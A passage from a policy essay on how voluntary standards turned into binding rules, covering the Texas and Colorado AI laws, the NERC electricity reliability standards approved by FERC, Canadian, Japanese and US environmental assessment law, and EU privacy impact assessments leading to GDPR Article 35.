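The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if its own internal review uncovers the violation and it substantially complies with NIST's framework or another recognised one. It can also have a defence if it finds the violation through testing, even without a framework. The provision therefore rewards companies for looking for their own violations, and a company that adopts a framework but never looks gains nothing from it. Fryc describes the defence a little more broadly, as one for companies that comply with a recognised framework.

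Texas still lets companies choose among frameworks. If two recognised frameworks provide the same defence, a company that cares only about the defence will choose the cheaper one, so the least demanding recognised framework sets the real standard. Someone then has to decide which frameworks are recognised. Fryc notes that most of the pending bills don't address this, although a New York bill would let the attorney general name the acceptable standards.

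Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. Following one of these also gave companies a defence against the attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act while warning of a "complex compliance regime". Industry resisted it strongly, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement while the case continued. A working group set up by the governor released a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

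Shook, Hardy & Bacon report that the new law removes the defences, and Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) indeed contains no defence for following an outside framework and mentions neither NIST nor ISO. Complying with the Act is also no defence under any other law. Companies lost less than this suggests, because the new law also drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the risk management programme. Instead, companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

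Writing NIST's voluntary framework into Colorado's 2024 Act did not make it permanent. The companies that had to assess themselves under the Act helped get that duty removed, though the state kept disclosure. This is only weak evidence against entrenchment, because Colorado loosened its law instead of trying to tighten it.

### The electricity industry's rule-maker gains legal power

North American utilities founded a reliability council in 1968, three years after a major blackout. The organisation, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote standards for planning and operating the grid, and utilities followed them voluntarily for nearly four decades. On 14 August 2003 another blackout hit an estimated 50 million people in the American Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force found that several organisations' violations of NERC's standards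 had directly contributed to the blackout. It called for a law to make the standards mandatory, with penalties, and for corrections to some of the standards.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then instructed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had mainly been an economic regulator of utilities, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC, which had written the voluntary rules. NERC would now write binding standards, but each one needed FERC's approval.

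FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), or Order 693, explains how the new system works. NERC drafts a standard and files it with an explanation of its purpose and how it was developed. FERC may approve it only if it is fair, reasonable and in the public interest. The statute requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. FERC cannot substitute its own text, but it can send a standard back with a deadline for a new version, or order NERC to write one on a particular problem.

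NERC submitted 107 standards in 2006. In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of them but ordered significant improvements to 56. It formally sent none back, and left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. Only 27 of the 107, about a quarter, became binding without an order for significant improvements.

FERC made the 56 flawed standards enforceable and demanded improvements at the same time. It did so because utilities were already following most of the standards voluntarily, and rejecting a flawed one would have left nothing in its place until NERC wrote a better one. The decision was probably sensible for the grid, but it shows how weak voluntary rules can become law because they already exist. A regulator with no existing standards would have had to write stronger ones or go without.

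Besides shaping the technical requirements, the industry influenced which organisations had to comply, because FERC relied on NERC's existing definition of the bulk electric system and its register of companies. In late 2006 NERC had refiled 20 of its standards, mostly to add ways of measuring compliance and grading violations, without adding or revising any requirements. As with the 1996 meat rule, the changes affected the consequences of a breach more than the content of the rules.

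Some commenters also wanted the standards to specify what utilities must achieve and let utilities choose the method. FERC accepted this for some situations but thought the method might be inseparable from the goal in most standards. Leaving out the method could make a standard hard to enforce and lead utilities to act inconsistently on a shared grid.

The case shows both strengthening and entrenchment. NERC's work allowed the government to impose a large body of technical rules about nineteen months after Congress acted, which would have been very hard to do from scratch. The documented violations also helped show why voluntary compliance wasn't enough. As with the meat rule, a disaster strongly influenced the timing. FERC credited the blackout and the task force's recommendations with helping to bring about the 2005 Act.

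### Should an industry write its own standard?

The case for letting an industry write its own standards is strongest in electricity. The people who run a grid know things about it that a regulator doesn't, which is why Congress told FERC to give weight to NERC's expertise. Unlike a new draft, NERC's standards had also been in use for years, so it was possible to see which ones utilities could follow and, after 2003, which ones needed correcting.

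Companies may also accept rules more readily when other companies helped to write them. Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *How do firms feel about participation by their peers*, tested this in an online experiment with 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. The managers judged changes to a chemical safety regulation, some suggested by other firms and some by safety experts. Among managers prompted to think about worker safety, the firms' suggestions were more popular than the experts', even when the managers did not know that either group had been involved. Managers prompted to think about business success showed no significant support for either set of changes.

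Managers preferred the firms' suggestions without knowing who had made them, so the preference must have come from the content. It seems more likely that the suggestions struck managers as practical ways to protect workers than as cheaper rules. If lower cost had been the appeal, managers thinking about profit should have liked the suggestions most, and they didn't. This is suggestive at best, because 121 people divided among several groups is a small sample, and a real preference among the business-minded managers could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also measured what managers thought of the rules, not whether the rules made anyone safer.

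When managers learned that other firms had taken part in the consultation, they viewed the state's authority to regulate more favorably, but not the regulation itself. Consultation may therefore help a government that struggles to get its rules obeyed, but it is unlikely to improve managers' opinion of the rules themselves.

The main objection to letting an industry write its own standards is that industry bodies usually work by agreement, so members with poor practices have a say in the result. FERC had warned that a standard must do more than reflect consensus around the "lowest common denominator". Agreement can also favour some members over others, much as California's gasoline rules suited Arco. The statute guards against this by barring FERC from deferring to NERC on competition. People outside the industry, such as households that lose power or applicants rejected by a hiring system,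 may have the most at stake but no say in the standard.

An industry's expertise and experience are good reasons to let it write the first draft of a rule, but much weaker reasons to let it decide the final version, since a regulator can learn from a draft without accepting it.

### Who can tighten a borrowed standard?

Whether a borrowed standard gets stricter depends mostly on a public body's power to reject it, order changes and keep it up to date. Courts can reject a procedure, as the Supreme Court did with the bank's and the city's. But they act only when somebody sues, they judge one set of facts at a time, and nobody expects them to review old decisions on a schedule. A weak procedure can therefore stay acceptable for a long time if it becomes normal and few people challenge it.

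A statute that names a particular edition of a standard stays tied to that edition until the legislature amends it. Texas instead refers to the most recent version of NIST's framework, so if NIST strengthens the framework, companies must do more to rely on it. A weaker version would make the Texas defence easier to obtain, also without a vote in Texas. A company that disliked a stricter version could look for another recognised framework. The Texas Legislature (2025) also overrode any city or county regulation of AI, which removed another route to stricter rules.

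FERC's powers are stronger because it reviews every standard, including revisions, and can start the process of changing one. Other regulators have had comparable powers over industry drafts. European privacy authorities refused to endorse the first version of an industry method for assessing RFID tags, the small radio labels attached to goods, and the European Commission decides whether to approve the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. But FERC still depends on NERC to write the standards. FERC allowed NERC to answer its 2007 directives with alternatives if NERC could show they were at least as effective, and FERC needs its own technical knowledge to judge such a claim.

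A regulator that can update rules can also remove them. FERC's *Retirement of Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2013) approved the deletion of 34 requirements from 19 standards. NERC had identified them as adding little protection or duplicating other rules, which were tests FERC had set the year before. Deleting such rules doesn't necessarily weaken a regime, and may free inspectors to check compliance with more important ones. But the regulator has to be able to tell useless requirements from those that companies merely find inconvenient.

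Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. FERC's staff published an assessment of every proposed standard before the commission decided anything, and about 50 organisations commented on it. Colorado's new AI law gives the attorney general broad power to write and revise rules, with a first set due by 1 January 2027. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

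## How did environmental assessment guidelines become binding law?

Canada's federal departments began assessing the environmental effects of projects under a Cabinet policy, and courts later held that these assessments were legally required. An environmental assessment is a study of how a dam, road or mine would affect its surroundings, done before anyone commits to building it. The United States had already required its federal agencies to do such studies under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in January 1970. Canada's Cabinet decided in December 1973 that significant federal projects should be evaluated too, and approved the outlines of a process in April 1974.

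The Canadian process was deliberately non-binding. Gilmour, Mellett and colleagues explain in *From "Guideline Order" to "Impact Assessment"* that it directed departments to assess projects they carried out, funded, approved or hosted on federal land, but did not legally require them to. Established departments feared that the new Department of the Environment would grow at their expense, and they wanted to keep their discretion and avoid public scrutiny and lawsuits.

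Canada had no federal assessment statute in force until 1995, although Ontario passed its own in 1975. The voluntary process may have helped delay a federal statute, but the departments would have had the same reasons to resist one without it.

Pressure for firmer rules grew. Between 1974 and 1977, a public inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley held open hearings, produced 40,000 pages of text and evidence, and led to a ten-year moratorium on construction. The inquiry ran outside the Cabinet's assessment process and showed Canadians what a thorough assessment could look like. The Cabinet ordered an evaluation of its process in 1983, according to *Environmental Impact Assessment in Canada* (Robertson, 1989), a background paper for Parliament. The process seemed ad hoc and the public had little confidence in it, so in June 1984 the Cabinet replaced its earlier directives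 with a formal order.

### The 1984 Guidelines Order

The *Environmental Assessment and Review Process (EARP) Guidelines Order* (1984), as published by the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, called itself a set of guidelines and described a "self assessment process". The department with the power to decide on a project had to screen it for possible harm and then choose among several outcomes:

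- If the harm was insignificant, or known technology could reduce it enough, the project could go ahead with any necessary measures.
- If the effects were unknown, the department had to study them further or send the project to a public review.
- If the harm was significant, or the public was concerned enough, the project had to go to a public review.
- If the harm was unacceptable, the department had to change the project and screen it again, or abandon it.

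A panel appointed by the environment minister conducted each public review. It had to be unbiased and hold open hearings, but it could only make recommendations, and ministers decided what to do with them.

Almost every duty in the Order used the word "shall", but departments continued to treat the Order as advice. Some issued permits without completing, or even starting, an assessment. The Order gave the environment minister's review office the job of reporting publicly on how departments applied the process, but no power to punish those that ignored it.

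### How courts read a guideline as law

The first important test concerned the Rafferty and Alameda dams in Saskatchewan. The dams needed a federal licence because the Souris River flows from Saskatchewan into North Dakota and back into Canada through Manitoba. The environment minister issued the licence in June 1988 without a federal assessment, even though the Order was the minister's own. The Canadian Wildlife Federation sued. The minister replied that the project was provincial, built on provincial land with provincial money, and that Saskatchewan had already reviewed it.

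The Federal Court rejected this defence in April 1989 in *Canadian Wildlife Federation Inc. v. Canada (Minister of the Environment)*. Because the minister had made the Order under a statutory power to establish guidelines for other departments, the court classed it as an enactment or regulation, which can create enforceable rights, rather than a mere description of policy. The court held that complying with the Order was a condition of issuing the licence, so the minister had exceeded the powers of the office by issuing it without complying. It also found that a federal assessment would not duplicate Saskatchewan's, which had not examined the effects in North Dakota or Manitoba. The court cancelled the licence and ordered the minister to comply with the Order.

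An appeal court upheld the ruling in June, relying partly on the repeated "shall". On 31 August the minister let the work resume under a stricter licence. Because the minister had still not appointed a public review panel, this decision led to another case, the Federal Court of Appeal's *Fédération canadienne de la faune Inc. c. Canada (Ministre de l'Environnement)* (1990).

The question reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over a second dam, which Alberta was building on the Oldman River. The federal transport minister had approved the work after considering only its effect on navigation. An environmental group, Friends of the Oldman River Society, asked the courts to require a federal assessment. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled for the group in *Friends of the Oldman River Society v. Canada (Minister of Transport)* (1990), holding that the Order bound both the transport minister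 and the fisheries minister.

In January 1992 the Supreme Court agreed that the Order was binding. Ministers need no special authority from Parliament to give their officials ordinary instructions. But here Parliament had provided a specific power, and using it required a formal order with Cabinet approval, which suggested that the Order was meant to be more than an internal instruction.

The Supreme Court also limited who had to comply. The Order applied only where a federal body had an "affirmative regulatory duty", meaning a valid federal statute already gave it a decision to make about the project. The transport minister had such a duty because substantially obstructing a navigable river required the minister's approval. The fisheries minister had only a power to request information, so the Order didn't bind that minister. This limit helped the Order survive a constitutional challenge.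 Canadian provinces control most local projects, but the court accepted federal assessment as a way to inform decisions that federal bodies already had to make.

The rulings strengthened the process in a way the departments hadn't intended. American courts partly accepted employers' own idea of compliance when they considered grievance procedures, but the Canadian courts held departments to the words the Cabinet had approved. The judgment had limited effect on the Oldman River itself because Alberta had largely finished the dam by then.

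The Canadian case is a limited guide to voluntary practice by firms because the organisations using the voluntary process were mainly government departments. Citizens could sue a minister for ignoring an order made under a statute, but a company's own assessment policy is not such an order, so a court could not make it binding by the same reasoning. Departments also had different motives from firms, as they were protecting their discretion and territory more than profits. Private companies mostly entered the Canadian process when they applied for permits.

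### What the Act kept from the Order

The Canadian government introduced an assessment bill in 1990, while the Oldman River case was still in the courts. The bill became the *Canadian Environmental Assessment Act* (1992) but took effect only in January 1995, after revisions had generally widened its reach and officials had written the main regulations.

The six features used earlier to compare regimes show how much carried over.

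| Feature | Guidelines Order, 1984 | Act, in force from 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | The federal department with a decision to make | The same body, renamed the "responsible authority" |
| Trigger | Federal projects, money or land, or effects on an area of federal responsibility | Federal projects or money, transfers of federal land for a project, or permits on a published list |
| Content | Environmental effects, directly related social effects and public concerns | Similar, plus accidents, cumulative effects and feasible ways to reduce harm |
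| Who judges | The department, with advice from a panel on serious cases | The same, with two further types of assessment and a larger role for the environment minister |
| Who may see it | The public could see information on proposals and everything submitted to a panel | Each authority had to keep a public registry of assessment records |
| Bad result or breach | Change or abandon the project, or send it to a panel | No federal approval if significant harm was likely and could not be justified |

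Whoever drafted the Act had clearly worked from the Order. The Act kept the department's control of its own assessment, screening before full review, and some of the wording. Under the Order, departments were to assess a project early, "before irrevocable decisions are taken", and the Act required the same "before irrevocable decisions are made". Departments were also to list projects too harmless to assess and others so harmful that they went straight to a panel. The Act similarly had a list of excluded projects and another of large projects that needed a "comprehensive study".

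Environment Canada's *DOE's CEAA Handbook* (1995), written for the department's staff, called the triggers in the Act and the Order "roughly analogous". It also said that the published list of permits effectively replaced the Supreme Court's test of an affirmative regulatory duty. A department could now check the list instead of arguing about whether it had such a duty.

The Act was stricter than the Order in some respects and looser in others. The Order had covered any project on federal land, whereas the Act's land trigger applied only when the government sold, leased or otherwise transferred the land to make a project possible. The Act also dropped the Order's explicit instruction that departments with specialist knowledge advocate for the interests they protected. But it let review panels summon witnesses, which the Order had forbidden.

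Parliament kept self-assessment despite known objections. In 1989 Robertson noted that departments might fail to assess projects "either inadvertently or by design", and that whoever proposed a project determined the scope of the first assessment. Some critics wanted every assessment sent to the environment minister. Parliament's choice looks like entrenchment, but NEPA also has agencies assess their own proposals, so a Canadian law based directly on it might have had the same weakness.

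It is also unclear how much the courts influenced the decision to legislate. The environment department had published a discussion paper on reform in 1987 and consulted the public before the first Rafferty-Alameda ruling. The bill was already before Parliament when the Supreme Court ruled, as Saunders and Beauregard (1992) told their Justice Department colleagues in *The Oldman case and the environment*. The rulings probably made a statute easier to pass. Once departments already had to obey the Order, they had less to gain from resisting a law, and a law would at least make clear when they had to assess.

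### The 2012 cuts

Under the Act, departments had to assess thousands of projects a year. More than 99% of these assessments were screenings, many of them for inconsequential activities that needed a routine permit. Departments also had considerable freedom to decide how much of a project to examine. In 2006, for example, a court accepted a federal assessment that covered work on a creek and its banks for the Fort Hills oil sands project but left out the mine. A provincial process had reviewed the wider project.

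The courts had strictly enforced the duty to assess a project but gave departments much more freedom over how much of it to assess. In a 2010 case about the Red Chris mine in British Columbia, the Supreme Court ruled that a department could not avoid a comprehensive study by defining a large project as a smaller one. Parliament soon changed the provision on which the ruling was based.

Stephen Harper's Conservative government then replaced the whole Act in a 2012 budget bill. The 1992 Act had covered every project with a listed federal connection unless a regulation excluded it. The new one covered only projects that were on a list or that the environment minister chose. *In full retreat* (Gibson, 2012) reports that the number of active assessments fell from about 3,000 in April 2010 to 70 in the new law's first month, most of them left over from the old system. Almost all of the government's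 own projects went unassessed.

The law ended most assessments, but some rules became tougher for the few projects still covered. Companies could now face penalties for going ahead without permission, whereas the 1992 Act had left punishment to other statutes. Three specialist agencies replaced the many departments that had been responsible for assessments, which ended much of the self-assessment that critics had complained about since the 1980s.

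The inherited design probably made the law easier to cut back. Screening nearly everything produced a lot of minor paperwork, which a government could abolish while claiming to focus on major projects. The old Act also already listed major projects that required comprehensive studies, and the 2012 list largely reproduced that one. Under the old Act, the list had determined only how thoroughly a project would be assessed. Gibson adds that some departments had been reluctant participants from the start, so they were unlikely to defend the screenings.

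Politics mattered at least as much. A leaked briefing shows that officials had planned similar changes by January 2009. Gibson thinks the government waited for the majority it won in 2011 because it knew the changes were controversial. If so, putting the process in a statute had delayed the cuts, because replacing the Act required a vote in Parliament. Robertson had warned that the Cabinet could change the 1984 Order "at will", without any real public scrutiny.

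Gibson strongly favours broader assessment, while Gilmour and colleagues are practising lawyers who are more sympathetic to companies' complaints about delay. They still agree on the scale of the reduction. Neither account shows how much environmental harm the lost screenings prevented, so it is hard to tell how much protection Canada gave up.

### A wider law and the Supreme Court's response

Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the 2015 election after promising to restore lost environmental protections. Their Impact Assessment Act took effect in August 2019. It required assessors to consider 20 factors, including climate commitments and sustainability, and let anyone participate. But it kept the 2012 system of listed projects and did not bring back the thousands of routine screenings that the previous government had cut. That could mean that few people missed the screenings, or that departments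 would have resisted taking them on again.

The new Act also changed the test for the final decision. Under the 2012 law, the government first decided whether a project would cause significant harm in areas of federal responsibility, and then whether the circumstances justified that harm. Under the 2019 law, it decided whether the harm was in the public interest, considering several wider factors. Alberta challenged the Act, and in October 2023 the Supreme Court ruled five to two that most of it was unconstitutional.

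The majority objected mainly that the Act's definition of federal effects went beyond federal powers and that those effects did not really drive the decisions. For example, a mine might slightly damage fish habitat, which is a federal matter, and also emit a lot of greenhouse gas. Officials could use the emissions to make the fish damage look worse and then block the whole mine, even if Parliament had no power to regulate the mine. Gilmour and colleagues trace this problem to the 2012 law, which was the first to allow an assessment when there was no separate federal decision for it to inform.

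The old link to an existing federal decision had helped to produce thousands of trivial screenings, but it had also kept assessment within federal powers. The court upheld one part of the 2019 Act, which covers projects on federal land or outside Canada. Under that part, federal bodies still decide for themselves whether a project is likely to cause significant harm, much as they did in 1984.

The court's opinion was advisory and did not strike down the Act, but Parliament amended the Act in June 2024. The amendments limit federal effects to "non-negligible adverse" changes and restore a version of the two-step decision. Gilmour and colleagues, who analysed the draft amendments, doubted that the changes were enough, because officials could still weigh non-federal harm when deciding whether to allow a project. In 2025 Parliament passed the Building Canada Act, which lets the Cabinet name projects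 of national interest and treats the findings needed for federal approval as already made in the projects' favour.

### Japan's guidelines and statute

Japan also had Cabinet-approved guidelines before it had a statute, but its government tried to pass a law first. An assessment bill went to parliament in 1981, met resistance from industry and the ministry that oversaw industry, and lapsed in 1983. In August 1984, the Cabinet instead adopted guidelines for large projects. Ministries applied them through administrative guidance, the Japanese practice of steering companies by official request. These requests carry weight because the officials who make them often control permits.

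Japan passed its Environmental Impact Assessment Law in 1997, when it was the last member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without such a statute. The law took full effect in 1999. Like the guidelines, it focused on listed types of large project and had the developer carry out the assessment. It added power stations, which the guidelines had left to the industry ministry. It also introduced early consultation on what an assessment should cover and allowed the environment agency to comment without being invited.

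The guidelines plausibly forestalled legislation, since they gave the government something to offer in place of the failed bill and no statute followed for thirteen years. But the bill's opponents had already defeated it, so the guidelines may have been all that was possible at the time. They also gave ministries and developers years of practice with a method that the law could then extend. Unlike in Canada, no court forced the government to legislate by ruling that the guidelines were binding.

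### The United States, where the duty came first

In the United States, the statute came before the guidelines, the reverse of the order in Canada and Japan. Through NEPA, Congress required federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement on any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The act listed what the statement should cover, including alternatives to the proposal, but contained little about procedure. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, initially issued guidelines and then, in 1978, regulations that bound all agencies.

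In the United States, citizens could sue to enforce environmental assessment requirements from the start. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh environmental effects seriously when licensing nuclear plants, and could not just attach a statement to the file. Canadian courts did not establish a comparable duty until 1989. American agencies nevertheless assess their own proposals, as Canadian departments did, so a regime can rely on self-assessment without having begun as a voluntary one.

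The United States started with a statute, but its detailed rules were still cut. In February 2025, following an order from President Donald Trump, the council announced that it was withdrawing its regulations, and the withdrawal took effect in April. Agencies still have to obey NEPA but now rely on their own procedures. As with Canada's Order, the executive could remove rules it had written itself much more easily than a duty in a statute.

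The US Supreme Court weakened the check on agencies a month later. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a lower court had faulted the railway regulator for approving a new line to carry crude oil from Utah without fully considering the additional drilling and refining it might cause. The Supreme Court disagreed, with no dissents. It held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects over which they have no authority, and told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what an assessment covers. Agencies gained more freedom to decide how much work the duty to assess required, although Congress had not changed that duty.

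## What did mandatory privacy assessments keep from the voluntary ones?

Privacy officials borrowed much of the idea of an impact assessment from environmental law. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a study of how a project, such as a new database or identity card, will affect people's privacy, made before the project starts. *Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009) traces the method's history up to 2008. People affected by large building projects had grown cynical about environmental impact statements, because where a law required only a document, a developer could comply and still gloss over the harm. Privacy specialists came to prefer "assessment" to "statement", which suggested a process in which an organisation consults people, publishes what it finds and changes its design.

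Only part of that process became compulsory in the European Union. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, left organisations to assess themselves, as the voluntary handbooks had. The regulation added a legal test for when an assessment is required, fines, and a duty to consult the regulator in some cases. But organisations do not have to publish their assessments, and they can often avoid consulting the people affected.

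### Handbooks and early statutes

New Zealand's deputy privacy commissioner, Blair Stewart, published two of the earliest formal papers on privacy impact assessments (PIAs) in 1996. The commissioner's office began encouraging assessments at about the same time, amid public concern over a driver licensing scheme, and issued a handbook in 2002. In Canada, a parliamentary committee had recommended "privacy impact statements" by 1984, but the Cabinet refused to require one for every bill. The provinces acted before the federal government. From June 1998, Ontario's departments had to complete a PIA before the Cabinet would approve an information technology project. The federal government issued guidelines in 2002, after a public outcry forced one department to dismantle a huge database on Canadians.

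Most of these early assessors were government bodies following official policy, so "voluntary" often meant only that no statute required an assessment, as with Canada's environmental process. Companies took part much less.

Some laws also came early. A 1990 Australian Act on data matching (comparing records held by different agencies) required agencies to document why they needed a programme and which alternatives they had rejected, but Australia's privacy commissioner did not publish general guidelines on privacy impact assessments until 2006. Alberta required assessments in public health care from 1999, and the officials who designed them had a background in environmental management.

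Clarke thinks some of these laws produced poor privacy impact assessments (PIAs). British Columbia made PIAs compulsory for public agencies in 2002, but the assessments examined little more than whether a project complied with the province's privacy law. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service had issued PIA guidance in 1996. The E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to assess new systems that handle identifiable information, have a senior official review each assessment, and publish it where practicable. Clarke considers the American contribution "largely negative" and describes the Department of Homeland Security's assessments as PIAs in name only.

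Clarke's standard is demanding because it requires an assessor to consider public expectations as well as the law. Codification did not necessarily cause the narrowness, because the tax service's guidelines were already narrow in 2000, two years before Congress acted. The American law also made publication the normal practice, unlike the later Article 35.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned a study of practice abroad and published its own handbook in December 2007. The handbook had organisations screen each project to decide whether it needed a full-scale privacy impact assessment (PIA), a small-scale one or none. Clarke, who worked on the ICO project, argues that requiring a PIA every time would encourage people to fill in checklists instead of thinking, so a screening step makes sense even in a compulsory system. The later code of practice,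 ICO (2014), still described a PIA as work done with "the people affected".

### An industry writes its own method for radio tags

In May 2009 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked industry to write a privacy assessment method for radio-frequency identification (RFID). An RFID tag transmits a number when a reader sends it a radio signal. Shops use tags to track stock, but if a tag still works after a customer leaves the shop with it, anyone with a suitable reader could recognise that customer.

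The request came in a non-binding recommendation. ENISA, the EU's network security agency, quotes it as asking industry to work "in collaboration with relevant civil society stakeholders". The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities, would then decide whether to endorse the method. EDRi, a digital rights network that took part, reports that industry did the drafting and other participants could comment after three of the five meetings.

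Industry submitted the first draft, the *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications*, on 31 March 2010. Under it, a company would sort its RFID system into one of four levels, depending on whether the system used personal data and whether individuals would carry the tags. For any system above the lowest level, the company would describe the system, list the protections in place and declare it ready or not ready for use. According to the preface, the method should not impose a burden that would limit European competitiveness.

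The Working Party refused to endorse this draft in July. According to EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2010), the Working Party's main complaint was that no section explicitly required companies to identify privacy risks, so nobody could judge whether the protections were adequate. ENISA also found that the draft followed no tested method of risk assessment.

The Working Party also objected to how the draft treated tags that people carry. The draft would class a coat tag that holds only a serial number as containing no personal data. The Working Party held that the tag does contain personal data once somebody wears the coat, because the number singles out that person even if nobody knows their name. A shop therefore had to consider tracking by strangers as well as its own use of the tag. Finally, the Commission had recommended that shops switch tags off at the point of sale unless an assessment found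 no likely threat to privacy, and the Working Party wanted the method to treat switching them off as the default.

The revised *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2011) centred on risk. The shop selling the coat would now describe its system, list the ways it could threaten privacy, and estimate how likely and how serious each threat was. It would then choose measures to reduce those risks and record any that remained. An annex listed sample risks, such as a retailer reading every tag within range. The framework also stated that shops should switch tags off at the till unless customers agreed otherwise, and that companies should consult affected groups, such as employees and customers, "as far as is appropriate".

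The revised version cited the British handbook and used its division into full-scale and small-scale assessments. A shared distinction this specific is good evidence that the handbook, a regulator's voluntary guide, shaped the industry's method.

Industry kept much of its original design, including the four levels. A shop that held no personal data apart from the numbers on its tags would need only a small-scale assessment, despite the Working Party's view that a tag someone carries is itself personal data. The shop could also deny customers the main protection, having the tags deactivated, if its own assessment found no likely threat, although this exception came from the Commission's recommendation.

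The revised draft was weaker on disclosure. It dropped the provision that companies should give the people affected, or their representatives, a summary of the assessment or information about the initial analysis. Companies still had to plan to make their reports available to regulators six weeks before using a system, but each country could now decide whether regulators would receive them automatically or only on request. None of the Working Party's three main objections had concerned publication.

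The Working Party endorsed the method on 11 February 2011. It had earlier rejected a series of drafts, according to IAPP (2011), the news service of an association of privacy professionals. The work took 21 months, although the Commission had expected a finished method within a year. EDRi's *RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework formally adopted* (2011) nevertheless called the result a sound basis for assessing risk. At the signing, the Commission's Neelie Kroes called the agreement "a good example for other industries", according to the announcement *Digital Agenda*.

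Two years later, the Working Party reported that take-up of the document had been "extremely low" and considered the lack of a legal duty a key reason. It had got the industry to improve the document because it could withhold its endorsement, but it could not make any shop carry out an assessment.

### The energy industry's template for smart meters

The Commission took the same approach with smart meters, which send readings of a household's energy use to its supplier. Frequent readings can reveal when people are home and which appliances they use. Researchers have used readings taken every two seconds to identify what a household was watching. In March 2012 the Commission recommended that member states adopt a common assessment template. A group made up mainly of industry representatives wrote it, using the RFID method as a starting point. Three privacy regulators attended the group's workshops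 as observers.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 04/2013 on the Data Protection Impact Assessment Template for Smart Grid* (2013) rejected the template as insufficiently mature. The template measured risks against a list of legal goals rather than by what could happen to people. For example, a household might receive a wrong bill or pay a higher price because of its habits, or burglars might learn from its data when the house was empty. The template also often confused threats with risks, and it did not match the risks to measures that would reduce them, such as encrypting readings that someone might intercept on their way to the supplier.

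More surprisingly, although European energy companies had drafted the template, the Working Party complained that its risks and protections were generic and did not "reflect industry experience". Unlike the North American utilities that wrote the grid standards, these companies were drafting outside their expertise. They had faced few privacy problems before smart meters, so they had little experience of the harms they were supposed to assess.

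The Working Party proposed that the Commission supply a general method and the industry add the details of its own systems. It also wanted companies, where they had the resources, to keep the assessors separate from the team building the system. It warned that a low risk score did not exempt companies from data protection law.

Industry added some sector-specific content, but Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the Working Party still called for improvement in its next opinion. The template stayed in use, and its second version, the Smart Grid Task Force's *Data Protection Impact Assessment Template for Smart Grid and Smart Metering systems* (2018), came out four months after the GDPR took effect.

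### What went into Article 35

The Commission proposed compulsory assessments in January 2012, in the bill that became the GDPR. Poor take-up of the RFID method probably did not prompt the proposal, since the method was then less than a year old. But negotiations lasted until 2016, and in April 2013 the Working Party cited the low take-up when it discussed the need for a legal duty. This is decent evidence of strengthening, because regulators used a documented failure of voluntary practice to argue for a stricter rule, though there is no way to tell how many legislators they persuaded.

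The wording of Article 35 comes more from earlier EU law than from industry. The EU's 1995 data protection directive had called for advance checks on uses of data "likely to present specific risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects". Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the EU's name for a compulsory PIA, where a use of data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's "rights and freedoms". The article's list of what a DPIA must contain closely matches the Commission's instructions for the smart-meter template. The Commission had put almost the same list in its bill six weeks before issuing those instructions, so in this case the expected law shaped the voluntary practice.

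The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) explain the new duty in detail. The table compares that duty with the voluntary handbooks.

| Feature | Voluntary handbooks | Article 35 and related GDPR rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody by statute, though some governments required it of their departments | The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data |
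| Trigger | A screening exercise or the organisation's own judgement | A likely high risk to people's rights and freedoms |
| Content | Effects on privacy, often including public concerns as well as legal compliance | The planned use of data, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks to people, and measures to address them |
| Who judges | The organisation | The organisation, then the regulator if a high risk remains |
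| Who may see it | Anyone, if the organisation followed advice to publish | The regulator, on request or when consulted; publication is optional |
| Bad result or breach | No legal penalty | Consultation before starting if a high risk remains; fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Organisations kept almost all of their control over their own assessments, including the choice of method. The guidelines set criteria that any method should meet, and their examples include the RFID and smart-meter methods along with four written by national regulators. This gave industry's work some official standing but entrenched it only weakly, because companies can ignore it and those that follow it still have to meet the criteria.

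The rules on when an assessment is required are much firmer than a handbook's advice. Article 35 gives three examples of high risk, including large-scale monitoring of public places, and national regulators must publish lists of other uses of data that need an assessment. The guidelines add nine warning signs, such as sensitive data, vulnerable people and new technology, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. A hospital that keeps patients' genetic and health records would need one, but a magazine that emails a daily digest to its subscribers would not. An organisation whose use of data shows the warning signs should record its reasons if it decides against an assessment.

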